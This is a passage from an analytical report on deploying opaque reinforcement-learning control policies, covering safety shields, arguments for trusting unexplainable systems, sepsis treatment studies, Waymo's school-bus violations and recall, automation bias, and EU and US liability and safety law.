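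The explanations cover the shield's decision, not the policy's. That may be enough for an operator who wants to know why the car braked. But if the policy keeps trying to accelerate towards obstacles, an engineer needs to know why, and the trees don't contain that information.

### What the guarantees assume

Each guarantee depends on a correct model, correct sensing and a specification that captures what people want. The braking shield shows what happens when one of these is wrong.

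| What is wrong | Result with the 11-metre shield |
|---|---|
| Model: the road is wet | The vehicle hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s |
| Sensing: the distance reading is 2 metres too high | It hits the obstacle at 3 to 4.5 m/s |
| Sensing: the sensors miss the obstacle | It can hit the obstacle at 10 m/s |
| Specification: a lorry is following closely | It stops in time, but the lorry may hit it |

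Methods that limit average cost learn from samples, so they don't need a model in advance. They assume that conditions in use will match those in the samples, and even then they limit only the average. Runtime assurance needs a model of how the system responds to the backup controller. A proof about an ACAS Xu network doesn't need a model of flight, but without one it doesn't show that following the network's advisories will prevent a collision.

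Sensing errors are more serious when the policy and the guardrail share the same sensors. If a faulty sensor places another aircraft a mile from its true position, a verified network will give the advisory that is correct for the false position. Separate sensors for the guardrail reduce this risk but require more equipment and cause more false alarms.

Specifications are hard to get right because people have to anticipate every relevant case, and requirements can contradict each other, as some of BCOOLER's limits did. A specification can also be too weak. For example, a car that never moves would satisfy a shield that only forbids collisions, so the reward still has to encourage driving.

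Engineers can check a model while the system is running. For example, a vehicle could compare how quickly it slows under gentle braking with what the model predicts, and allow more distance to stop if the road seems slippery. Disagreement between two sensors can also reveal some sensor faults. A missing requirement produces no such warning, because a car can stop in front of a lorry and still meet its specification.

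## The case for relying on a policy nobody can explain

A guardrail limits what a policy can do, but someone still has to decide whether to switch the policy on. For an opaque policy, the case for doing so has four premises:

1. The policy does better than the available alternative.
2. People can show that it is reliable without knowing how it works.
3. Its errors are bounded, or someone can catch them in time.
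4. Demanding an explanation would cost more than it gives.

The argument needs all four premises. A policy that does better on average can still cause a rare disaster, so its errors still need a limit. If a useful explanation were easy to get, it would be careless to go without one. Each premise is a claim about a particular use, so the argument can hold for a chiller plant but not for a hospital ward.

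### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems in medicine by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though why it works is still uncertain. In both cases, doctors had much stronger evidence that the drug worked than they had for any theory of how.

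London adds that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients on the theory that this would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice".

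This defence is weaker for some engineering applications than for medicine. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where people understand the causes well and explanations are reliable. Cooling plants and the magnetic control of plasma are more like structural engineering in this respect, so an explanation of a policy there would be easier to check and probably more useful.

London is also defending systems that diagnose or predict, and warns against choosing interventions based on the associations they learn. London's example is the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of death. That prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, but using it to decide who needed that care would have been a mistake. A treatment policy can't be defended this way because it chooses interventions. By London's standard, it would need a prospective trial against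 ordinary care.

### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, set out a general theory of how people can trust a result they can't trace. They call it computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show this:

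- comparisons with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result comes from a quirk of the model
- a record of successful and failed uses
- the judgement of experts

BCOOLER fits this scheme fairly well, because its developers checked its predictions against engineers' knowledge and then tested it against the existing rules.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods only move the problem, because if a second program explains the first, the user has to trust the second. This is a good argument against many post-hoc explanations. The decision tree that missed the ball in Pong, for example, would have misled anyone who used it to understand the original network. But the argument doesn't apply to a policy that people can read directly, such as the hotel chain's printed table of discounts.

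Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine an algorithm that correctly gives more serious cancer diagnoses to people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep giving these diagnoses, and patients may have surgery they don't need. Unnecessary surgery is hard to recognise, because a patient who would have been fine without it looks like a patient it cured. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal this. They also point out that many algorithms, unlike aspirin's mechanism, change as they receive new data.

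Even a reliable result doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first.

A policy leaves less room for this kind of disagreement because its output is the action. Its designers weighed the infection against the side effects when they wrote the reward, perhaps without noticing that they were making a moral choice. Relying on the policy therefore requires both evidence that it reliably earns its reward and a check that the designers weighed the harms as the patient would.

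### How little most policies control

Engineers usually limit errors by giving a policy very little to control. Rawat reviewed field deployments outside robotics and games and found that production systems confine reinforcement learning to one narrow, well-measured component. The rest of the system stays conventional, or at least unchanged.

| System | What the learned part does | What the surrounding system does |
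|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations | Nominates some of the candidate videos | A separate model ranks all the candidates |
| DiDi ride-hailing | Estimates the long-run value of possible matches | An existing program assigns drivers every two seconds |
| Facebook notifications | Scores sending against not sending | A PID controller keeps the volume close to the old system's |
| Video compression | Chooses one setting in the encoder | The encoder does everything else |

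The gains are typically only one or two percent over a well-tuned existing system. At YouTube, one change to the learning method raised the time people spent watching by 0.85 percent. Studies using simulators or old data report gains from tens of percent to more than 100 percent, but nobody has compared those policies with a live alternative.

When a policy controls only one setting that changes millions of times a day, its effect is easier to measure than that of a whole control system, and the surrounding system limits the damage from a bad choice. The successful deployments are therefore evidence for using an opaque component inside a system that people already trust, but they provide much less support for handing the whole system to an opaque policy.

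Even so, companies are careful. Meta would not let an undertrained policy bid for advertising space, because such a policy could lose millions of dollars within hours. To collect training data, its engineers varied the existing controller's bids by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5 percent. This was close to the most variation the company would accept, and it reduced performance by about half a percent during the two weeks of data collection.

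Rawat counts only deployments with good public documentation, which may favour narrow uses because their effects are easiest to measure. The survey also leaves out driverless cars. Waymo's learned planner proposes the car's entire path, so a narrow role for the learned policy is common but not essential. Waymo instead has a layer that can reject a path, and a very long record of driving.

### Rudin's objection

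Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the strongest case against the claim that requiring explainability sacrifices too much accuracy. Its claim that readable models can usually match opaque ones in accuracy holds up well for small control tasks with meaningful inputs, but is largely untested for harder tasks. Rudin also makes arguments that don't depend on equal accuracy.

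People often have relevant information that a model doesn't use. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending, doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider this themselves, but some may not realise that the program leaves it out. Similarly, a plant operator who knows that a pump is due for repair can't tell whether an opaque policy has already allowed for the pump's poor performance.

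Opaque models can also hide errors in their inputs. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information. If each item independently has a 1 percent chance of being entered wrongly, about 73 percent of forms contain at least one error. A judge who could see how each item affected the score would have a better chance of noticing an error.

Interpreting a model can also improve it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, different algorithms performed within 1 percent of each other. The large improvements came when the team interpreted the results, found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and tried again. Any argument that the drawbacks of explanations outweigh their benefits has to count these improvements among the benefits. BCOOLER's developers got a similar benefit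 without interpreting the network, by testing how its predictions changed when they changed the settings.

Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) acknowledges that such a rule would rarely, if ever, allow an opaque model. Developers can show that they searched for an interpretable model and found none, but this doesn't prove that none exists. Requiring a serious search would be more practical and would still expose cases where nobody had tried.

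London would object that patients die when doctors use a less accurate system, and Durán and Jongsma ask whether insisting on readable algorithms would defeat the purpose of using AI. Both objections depend on readability reducing accuracy, which Rudin disputes. Researchers have to settle whether it does separately for each task, by putting as much effort into the readable policy as into the opaque one.

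In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability even where it reduces accuracy. Clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret, and an accurate system doesn't help if they ignore it. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80 percent of cases, an opaque system in 90 percent and an interpretable one in 88 percent. If doctors follow the opaque system half the time and the interpretable one 80 percent of the time, regardless of whether it is right, they will be right in 85 percent of cases with the opaque system and 86.4 percent with the interpretable one. The result depends on how much an explanation changes what doctors do.

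### What practitioners say and what they do

There is some evidence that explanations change doctors' decisions less than doctors think. In 2023 Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose drug doses for patients described on a screen. An AI recommendation strongly influenced the doses they chose. Adding a simple explanation had no further effect, and the doctors who said they found the explanations useful were not the ones whose doses the explanations changed. No patient was at risk, and a better explanation might have had more effect. But the study is a good reason not to treat what practitioners say about explanations as evidence of how they use them.

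Managers' objections have sometimes changed a system's design, as with the hotel chain's coarse table. Rawat reports that explainability and reliability matter as much as performance in Meta's bidding program, because it spends advertisers' money. Both companies deployed something people could read. BCOOLER's developers made a smaller concession by having the controller add up energy use over a fixed period instead of using a discount factor, which facility managers found harder to reason about. The managers could then understand the goal, although nobody could explain the network's predictions.

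Other operators, such as the Google data-centre staff who asked for automatic control, cared more about saving effort. Reading an explanation of each setting would have added to their work.

According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations often use explanations internally to find faults, without showing them to users. This matches the engineering cases, where the people who most need to understand a policy are usually the ones trying to fix it.

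Most of these accounts come from the companies that built or bought the systems, so they contain little about operators who refused one. Doctors' reactions to a recent sepsis study are more informative because they include reasons for hesitating.

### The test case of sepsis

Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, and have to keep adjusting the doses as the patient's condition changes. Reinforcement learning is meant for repeated decisions like these, but none of the usual ways to develop a policy safely is available. Nobody has a simulator that reproduces septic shock faithfully, a policy can't explore freely on patients, and doctors chose the treatments in hospital records partly based on information they didn't write down.

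The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They sorted intensive-care patients into 750 types and used reinforcement learning to choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The policy was a table, not a deep network. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In records from other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones.

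A useless policy could also produce that last result. Doctors give unusually high doses to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. Any policy that recommends moderate doses will therefore seem to do well, because the patients whose doses differed most from its recommendations were already the sickest.

The researchers also used off-policy evaluation, weighting patients by how closely their whole treatment matched the policy's. Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2019 that such estimates can depend on very few patients, and can be wrong if the records omit something that influenced the doctors. The policy makes 18 decisions over three days. If doctors had an independent 60 percent chance of agreeing with it each time, only about one patient in 10,000 would receive treatment that matched it throughout.

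Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a much narrower decision, which was when to start vasopressin as a second vasopressor in patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first one. Their policy decided each hour whether to start it. The team trained the policy on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and evaluated it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

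The policy would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of these patients, whereas doctors started it in 31 percent. It would also have started the drug slightly earlier and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 percent lower when treatment matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The size and variety of the data make this much better evidence than a single hospital could provide. However, the result was sensitive to choices that the designers could reasonably have made differently:

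| Change to the analysis | Association with lower mortality |
|---|---|
| None | Odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | Odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.79 to 1.11 |
| Decisions every two hours instead of every hour | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weights for every part of the reward | Not statistically significant |
| Hospital and ward differences included, Pittsburgh data only | Odds ratio 0.87, interval 0.75 to 1.01 |

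The reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate and the norepinephrine dose. Medical knowledge doesn't determine exactly how much weight each should get, so a benefit that loses statistical significance when the weights change is weak support for the policy.

The other problem is confounding, because the records did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it changed both the chance of following the policy and the risk of death by about 46 percent. As one possibility, they suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer attention from staff.

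The kidney results also call for caution. Agreement with the policy was associated with 53 percent lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis. Yet The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of the study, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney problems. Those trials didn't test this policy's timing, so they don't refute it, but such a large effect would be surprising.

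Shapley analysis showed that the policy for starting vasopressin relied mainly on the time since shock began, the severity of organ failure, the norepinephrine dose and the lactate level. A doctor would find these factors sensible, but they don't show whether starting vasopressin when the policy recommends it saves lives.

The doctors who hesitated cited insufficient evidence, not the policy's opacity. Natalie Achamallah, a director of critical care quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. Jason Lesnick, reviewing the study for other clinicians, called it interesting but not a reason to change practice until there is more high-quality data.

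Neither the AI Clinician study nor the vasopressin study tested its policy on patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues say bedside use would first require randomised trials, and HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings. Rawat's March 2026 survey found no confirmed deployment in health care. Gazi and colleagues do cite recent clinical trials in which reinforcement learning personalised health support in daily life, such as prompts sent to a phone. A badly timed prompt may lead an annoyed user to delete the app, a much smaller harm than a wrong drug.

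A trial would matter more here than in most domains because doctors couldn't recognise the policy's individual mistakes. Between 28 and 43 percent of the patients in the outside hospitals died, so a death after a bad recommendation would look like any other. At the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 40 to 35 percent. A doctor supervising the policy could veto an obviously dangerous recommendation, but couldn't notice that the policy was slightly harmful on average.

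### Five uses compared

The four premises hold to very different degrees across the systems described so far. In the table, AlphaFold and its successors count as predictors that scientists use to decide what to test, and Waymo is the example for driving.

| Use | Better than the alternative? | Reliability shown without an explanation? | Errors bounded or caught? | Would demanding an explanation cost more than it gives? |
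|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins | Yes, far faster than measuring every structure | Mostly, through blind tests and confidence scores, but not for altered binding sites | Mostly, by laboratory tests, though good compounds that the model rejects go unnoticed | Yes, when a laboratory test follows anyway |
| Plasma | Partly: less design work for new shapes, but no proof of greater accuracy | Only for a few experiments on particular machines | Yes on most current machines, but a disruption could damage ITER | Probably not, since physicists could check an explanation and use it to correct failures |
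| Cooling | Yes, by 9 and 13 percent at BCOOLER's two sites | Yes, for the buildings and seasons tested | Yes, through limits and a return to the old rules | Probably, because cheaper tests of behaviour found the main fault, but nobody has tried an equally well-trained readable policy |
| Driving | Yes for injuries, not yet shown for deaths | Yes for the whole service, less so for each new release | Partly, since a separate layer rejects some dangerous paths but a crash can't be undone | Yes for a full explanation, no for readable outputs that help engineers investigate crashes |
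| Sepsis | Not shown | No, because the records are confounded and the result depends on the reward | No, because harm can be permanent and is hard to see in any one patient | Unclear, but an explanation could not replace a trial |

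## Responsibility and law when a learned system does harm

Operators can have good reasons to rely on an opaque policy and still hurt someone with it. Who is to blame and who has to pay are separate questions, and a company may owe compensation for a crash that nobody could fairly be blamed for.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called the responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which requires knowing roughly how it will behave. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict everything it will learn, and blaming the machine itself makes no sense. The machine may therefore hurt someone without anyone meeting the usual conditions for blame.

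Matthias considered reinforcement learning an especially clear case because training can continue during use. A machine that explores while it works will make mistakes as part of learning. BCOOLER explored in one decision out of twenty while in use, but the TCV policy's developers froze it before connecting it to the tokamak. The makers of a frozen policy can't foresee its every action, but they can test it as often as they like before putting it to use.

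Critics reply that people can be to blame for an outcome they couldn't predict in detail. Someone who lets a dog of unknown temper loose in a playground is at fault for doing so, even without knowing which child it will bite. By the same reasoning, a company is at fault for deploying a policy without enough evidence that the policy is safe. In 2021 the philosopher Daniel Tigard went further and denied that there is any gap in responsibility, arguing that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology.

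The dog comparison works only if the company was careless. Suppose a company tests its cars thoroughly and shows that they injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but one still kills a cyclist in a way no test suggested. Perhaps nobody is to blame, but the law can still make the company pay through strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that a lack of blame is only one of several responsibility gaps. Another arises when people can't explain what they did and why. An opaque policy can make this gap worse even if everyone agrees on who should pay, because the company can't tell the cyclist's family why the car acted as it did.

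### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system does harm, people may blame a human who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this description. The car's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators found that its poor oversight of safety drivers had contributed to the crash.

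The same investigators also found that the driver had been looking at a phone. Sometimes the nearest human really is at fault, and Elish's concept doesn't include a test for deciding when. A reasonable test is whether an attentive person with the same information, time and authority could reliably have prevented the harm. An attentive driver in Tempe might well have braked in time. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that usually drove itself, a dull job that people do badly.

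A 2020 experiment by Awad and colleagues provides some evidence for the tendency Elish describes. Participants judged hypothetical crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control and both made mistakes, and they blamed the human more than the machine. Judgements about invented crashes may not predict what a court would do, but they suggest that a company could benefit from having a human involved.

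### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so. The first case to attract attention was in Atlanta, on 22 September 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) how a driverless car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

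The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its bus camera footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found a series of violations that its bus drivers had never reported. By 20 November it had counted 19 since the start of the school year. The district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that in one of them, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025).

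Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. This caused no known trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed an update that stops the car from prioritising clearing the road over waiting.

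Waymo uses reinforcement learning in training its driver, but the recall report does not mention it, and no public evidence shows that it caused this fault. According to the report, a change elsewhere in the software exposed a conflict between two sensible requirements, a kind of failure that can also occur in conventional software.

This cause may not explain every violation. The Austin district's count starts in August, but Waymo did not deploy the faulty release widely until mid-September, so any earlier violation would need another explanation. Waymo linked only 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November.

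The district said that five of the 19 violations it had counted occurred after Waymo assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, because Waymo installed it gradually, but that can't explain the violations in the new year. By the middle of January the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

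One of the later cases involved human error. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't regulate companies, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students in Austin. Three cars in the opposite lane passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, the worker answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

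In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The causes of those later incidents are still unknown, and the query is not a finding that the update failed.

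Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a citation usually requires a camera or witness to catch the car.

Nobody is known to have been hurt in these incidents, but there are too few of them to show that the risk of injury is low. Even if none of the 24 Austin violations caused an injury, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk would still be about 12 percent per violation. People also disagree about how Waymo compares with human drivers, who committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations that the Austin district recorded that year. Waymo said after the update that its cars did better than people. Phil Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, estimates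 in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Settling this would require knowing how many times Waymo's cars and human drivers each met a stopped school bus, and those figures are not public.

### Who was responsible in Austin

Matthias's gap doesn't fit this case well. Waymo owns the cars, wrote the software, decided when to release it, and runs the remote assistance service. It also knew about the violations when it declined the school district's request to keep its cars off the road while students travelled to and from school. If one of those cars had later hit a student, Waymo could not have said that nobody foresaw the danger.

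The moral crumple zone fits better. In March 2026 the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing*, although the NTSB had not determined a cause and still hadn't explained why the worker answered "No". The worker did give the wrong answer, and the car then moved. But Waymo decided what question the car would send, who would answer it, and that a single answer could let the car proceed. The remote worker's mistake in January also can't explain the software fault that Waymo itself found in October.

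Waymo faced no serious consequence in Austin. The district issued tickets of $300, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Tickets for every violation in the district's November letter would have totalled $5,700. Koopman points out that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. He suggests a points system that would force a company to suspend some or all of its service after repeated dangerous violations.

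### What an explanation would have changed

Waymo's engineers had a useful explanation within weeks. They attributed the behaviour to an interaction between two parts of the software and predicted that changing the parts' priorities would stop it. They didn't need to know what each number in a network meant. But explaining one fault doesn't rule out others, and the engineers would need a separate explanation for each kind of violation that continued. If Waymo had tested the August release in enough simulations with stopped school buses, it might have caught the fault before any child encountered one of the cars.

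Koopman raises a related problem with Waymo's safety record. Either Waymo had failed to notice a fault that was there all along, or the fault was new and the company's earlier miles were evidence about different software. Waymo says the fault was new, so more than 100 million miles of driving did not show how one update would change its cars' behavior around school buses.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to provide video of each incident, along with the paths the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. Waymo also had to briefly explain the decision-making that led to each violation. If the video did not make the behaviour "fully interpretable", the company had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision.

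This requires readable outputs, which Waymo's system produces, but not an account of its networks. Those outputs would be useful to an investigator. If the planned path changed just after the car predicted that the bus would pull away, NHTSA could see that a wrong prediction came before the violation, but not why the network made that prediction.

NHTSA also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The regulator would learn more about the overall risk from that number than from any explanation of a single incident.

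Much of this information never reaches the public. NHTSA separately investigated Waymo's driving in school zones. The published copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers, probably because the company asked for confidentiality. The total number of school-bus incidents is also confidential.

A family has different needs. If the car in Austin had hit a student on 12 January, the bus's cameras would have shown that the car drove on while the stop arms were out, and the record of the question and answer would have shown the remote worker's part. With this evidence, the family could probably establish what happened without any explanation of the network. An explanation would matter more if Waymo argued that its software had worked properly and only the worker was at fault.

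In some cases a family would need more than video. On 23 January a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle near her school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it touched her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). That would have removed seven-eighths of the energy of the impact. But her family could fairly ask why the car was going 17 miles an hour past double-parked vehicles at a school, and video can't answer that. They would need to know whether the policy slows down where children may be hidden from view, which they could learn from tests on similar scenes.

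### Why supervision often fails

Companies and regulators often respond to an opaque system by asking a person to supervise it, but the fastest systems act too quickly for that. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something they see. In that time the TCV policy sends 2,500 sets of commands to the magnets, so only another automatic system can intervene quickly enough.

Slower systems give people time to review a decision, but not always grounds to disagree with it. An operator could study each of BCOOLER's settings for five minutes and still not know whether a different water temperature would use less energy. People in this position tend to accept the machine's proposals even when they have evidence that the proposals are wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

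In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to watch gauges in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 percent of a set of important events. Students with a usually reliable aid that failed to report those events responded correctly to only 59 percent, although their gauges showed the same information.

Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent in the least experienced group and from 82 to 46 percent in the most experienced. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions can't prevent the bias.

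In the Austin incident, the car had correctly stopped and the worker overruled it, so the evidence doesn't show automation bias. Other weaknesses of remote supervision might be relevant, such as a poor view of the scene or a delayed picture. When Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote workers, all of them refused to disclose how often these workers intervene, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. The delay between car and worker varied widely between companies, and many of Waymo's remote workers had no US driver's licence.

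Waymo could have required a second worker to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a school bus. Cars would then wait longer, which can also be dangerous. During a power cut in San Francisco, hundreds of stalled Waymos blocked junctions and emergency vehicles. Waymo's original rule about not blocking buses was meant to prevent that kind of obstruction.

### Liability for products in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive from 1985 and explicitly states that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

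With an opaque policy, proving a defect could be hopeless, so the directive shifts some of the burden. Suppose a delivery robot that walks with a learned policy falls on a pedestrian. The claim could proceed as follows:

1. The pedestrian presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a video and a medical report.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present this evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so handing over a file of network parameters would not be enough.
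3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It also does so if the robot broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. If the case is still too difficult to prove because the technology is so complex, the pedestrian needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes the rest.
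5. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that someone pushed the robot over.

Under the directive's recitals, which explain how to read it, the injured person doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. This makes the interpretability gap mainly the manufacturer's problem. A company that can't explain a fall may be unable to show that its robot was not at fault, so it has a financial reason to keep good logs and build policies it can examine.

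One of the manufacturer's defences can reopen the responsibility gap. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is harder than proving that its own engineers didn't foresee the failure. The defence should fail if a rival's test or a simple change to the simulator would have revealed the defect. Countries can also disallow this defence in some circumstances.

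The directive protects only people, and it doesn't cover property used exclusively for work. If a learned policy damaged the wall of a tokamak, the laboratory would have to rely on its contract or on other national law. The new presumptions also don't help someone suing the user of an AI system for carelessness. The European Commission proposed a separate directive for such claims in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

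### Duties before anyone is hurt

The EU's AI Act instead sets requirements that "high-risk" systems must meet before they are sold. These systems include components that protect the safe operation of an electricity grid. The provider must document how the system was built, test its accuracy and robustness, and make it log events automatically. The system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

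None of this requires a causal account of a network. The Act does give people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, but that right does not cover critical infrastructure such as power grids. A household that lost power because of a learned controller could not use it to find out why.

The Act also requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop a high-risk system, and that they be helped to remain aware of automation bias. Research on this bias suggests that awareness won't be enough, and a stop button is of little use when a fault does its damage in milliseconds. A provider who took the requirement seriously would combine human oversight with automatic limits.

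The EU has amended the Act to postpone these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Most of the duties won't apply directly to driverless cars or aircraft, because the Act leaves these to the rules for approving vehicles and aircraft.

Factory robots come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. If a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, the manufacturer must have an independent body assess it rather than certify it in-house. The regulation doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a policy that learned before sale and never changes afterwards.

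Most learned walking policies are not safety components, so this requirement may not apply to them, but other parts of the regulation could. A self-evolving or autonomous machine must not act outside its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data about the safety decisions that software makes, and keep those records for a year. They must keep a log of safety software versions for five years, so an investigator could at least find out which version was running when an accident happened.

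In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI. The proposal, which is not yet binding, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It follows the approach of a 2024 concept paper, which separated the explanations a pilot needs during a flight from those that engineers and accident investigators need later. The concept paper covered supervised and unsupervised learning but left reinforcement learning for later work, so it would not have offered a way to approve learned pilots like those on the X-62A.

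### Recalls in America, authorisation in Britain

US federal law doesn't require the government to approve a driverless car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA acts when it finds a safety defect. A company must report serious crashes involving automated driving within five days. It must also recall vehicles with a safety defect and fix them at its own expense.

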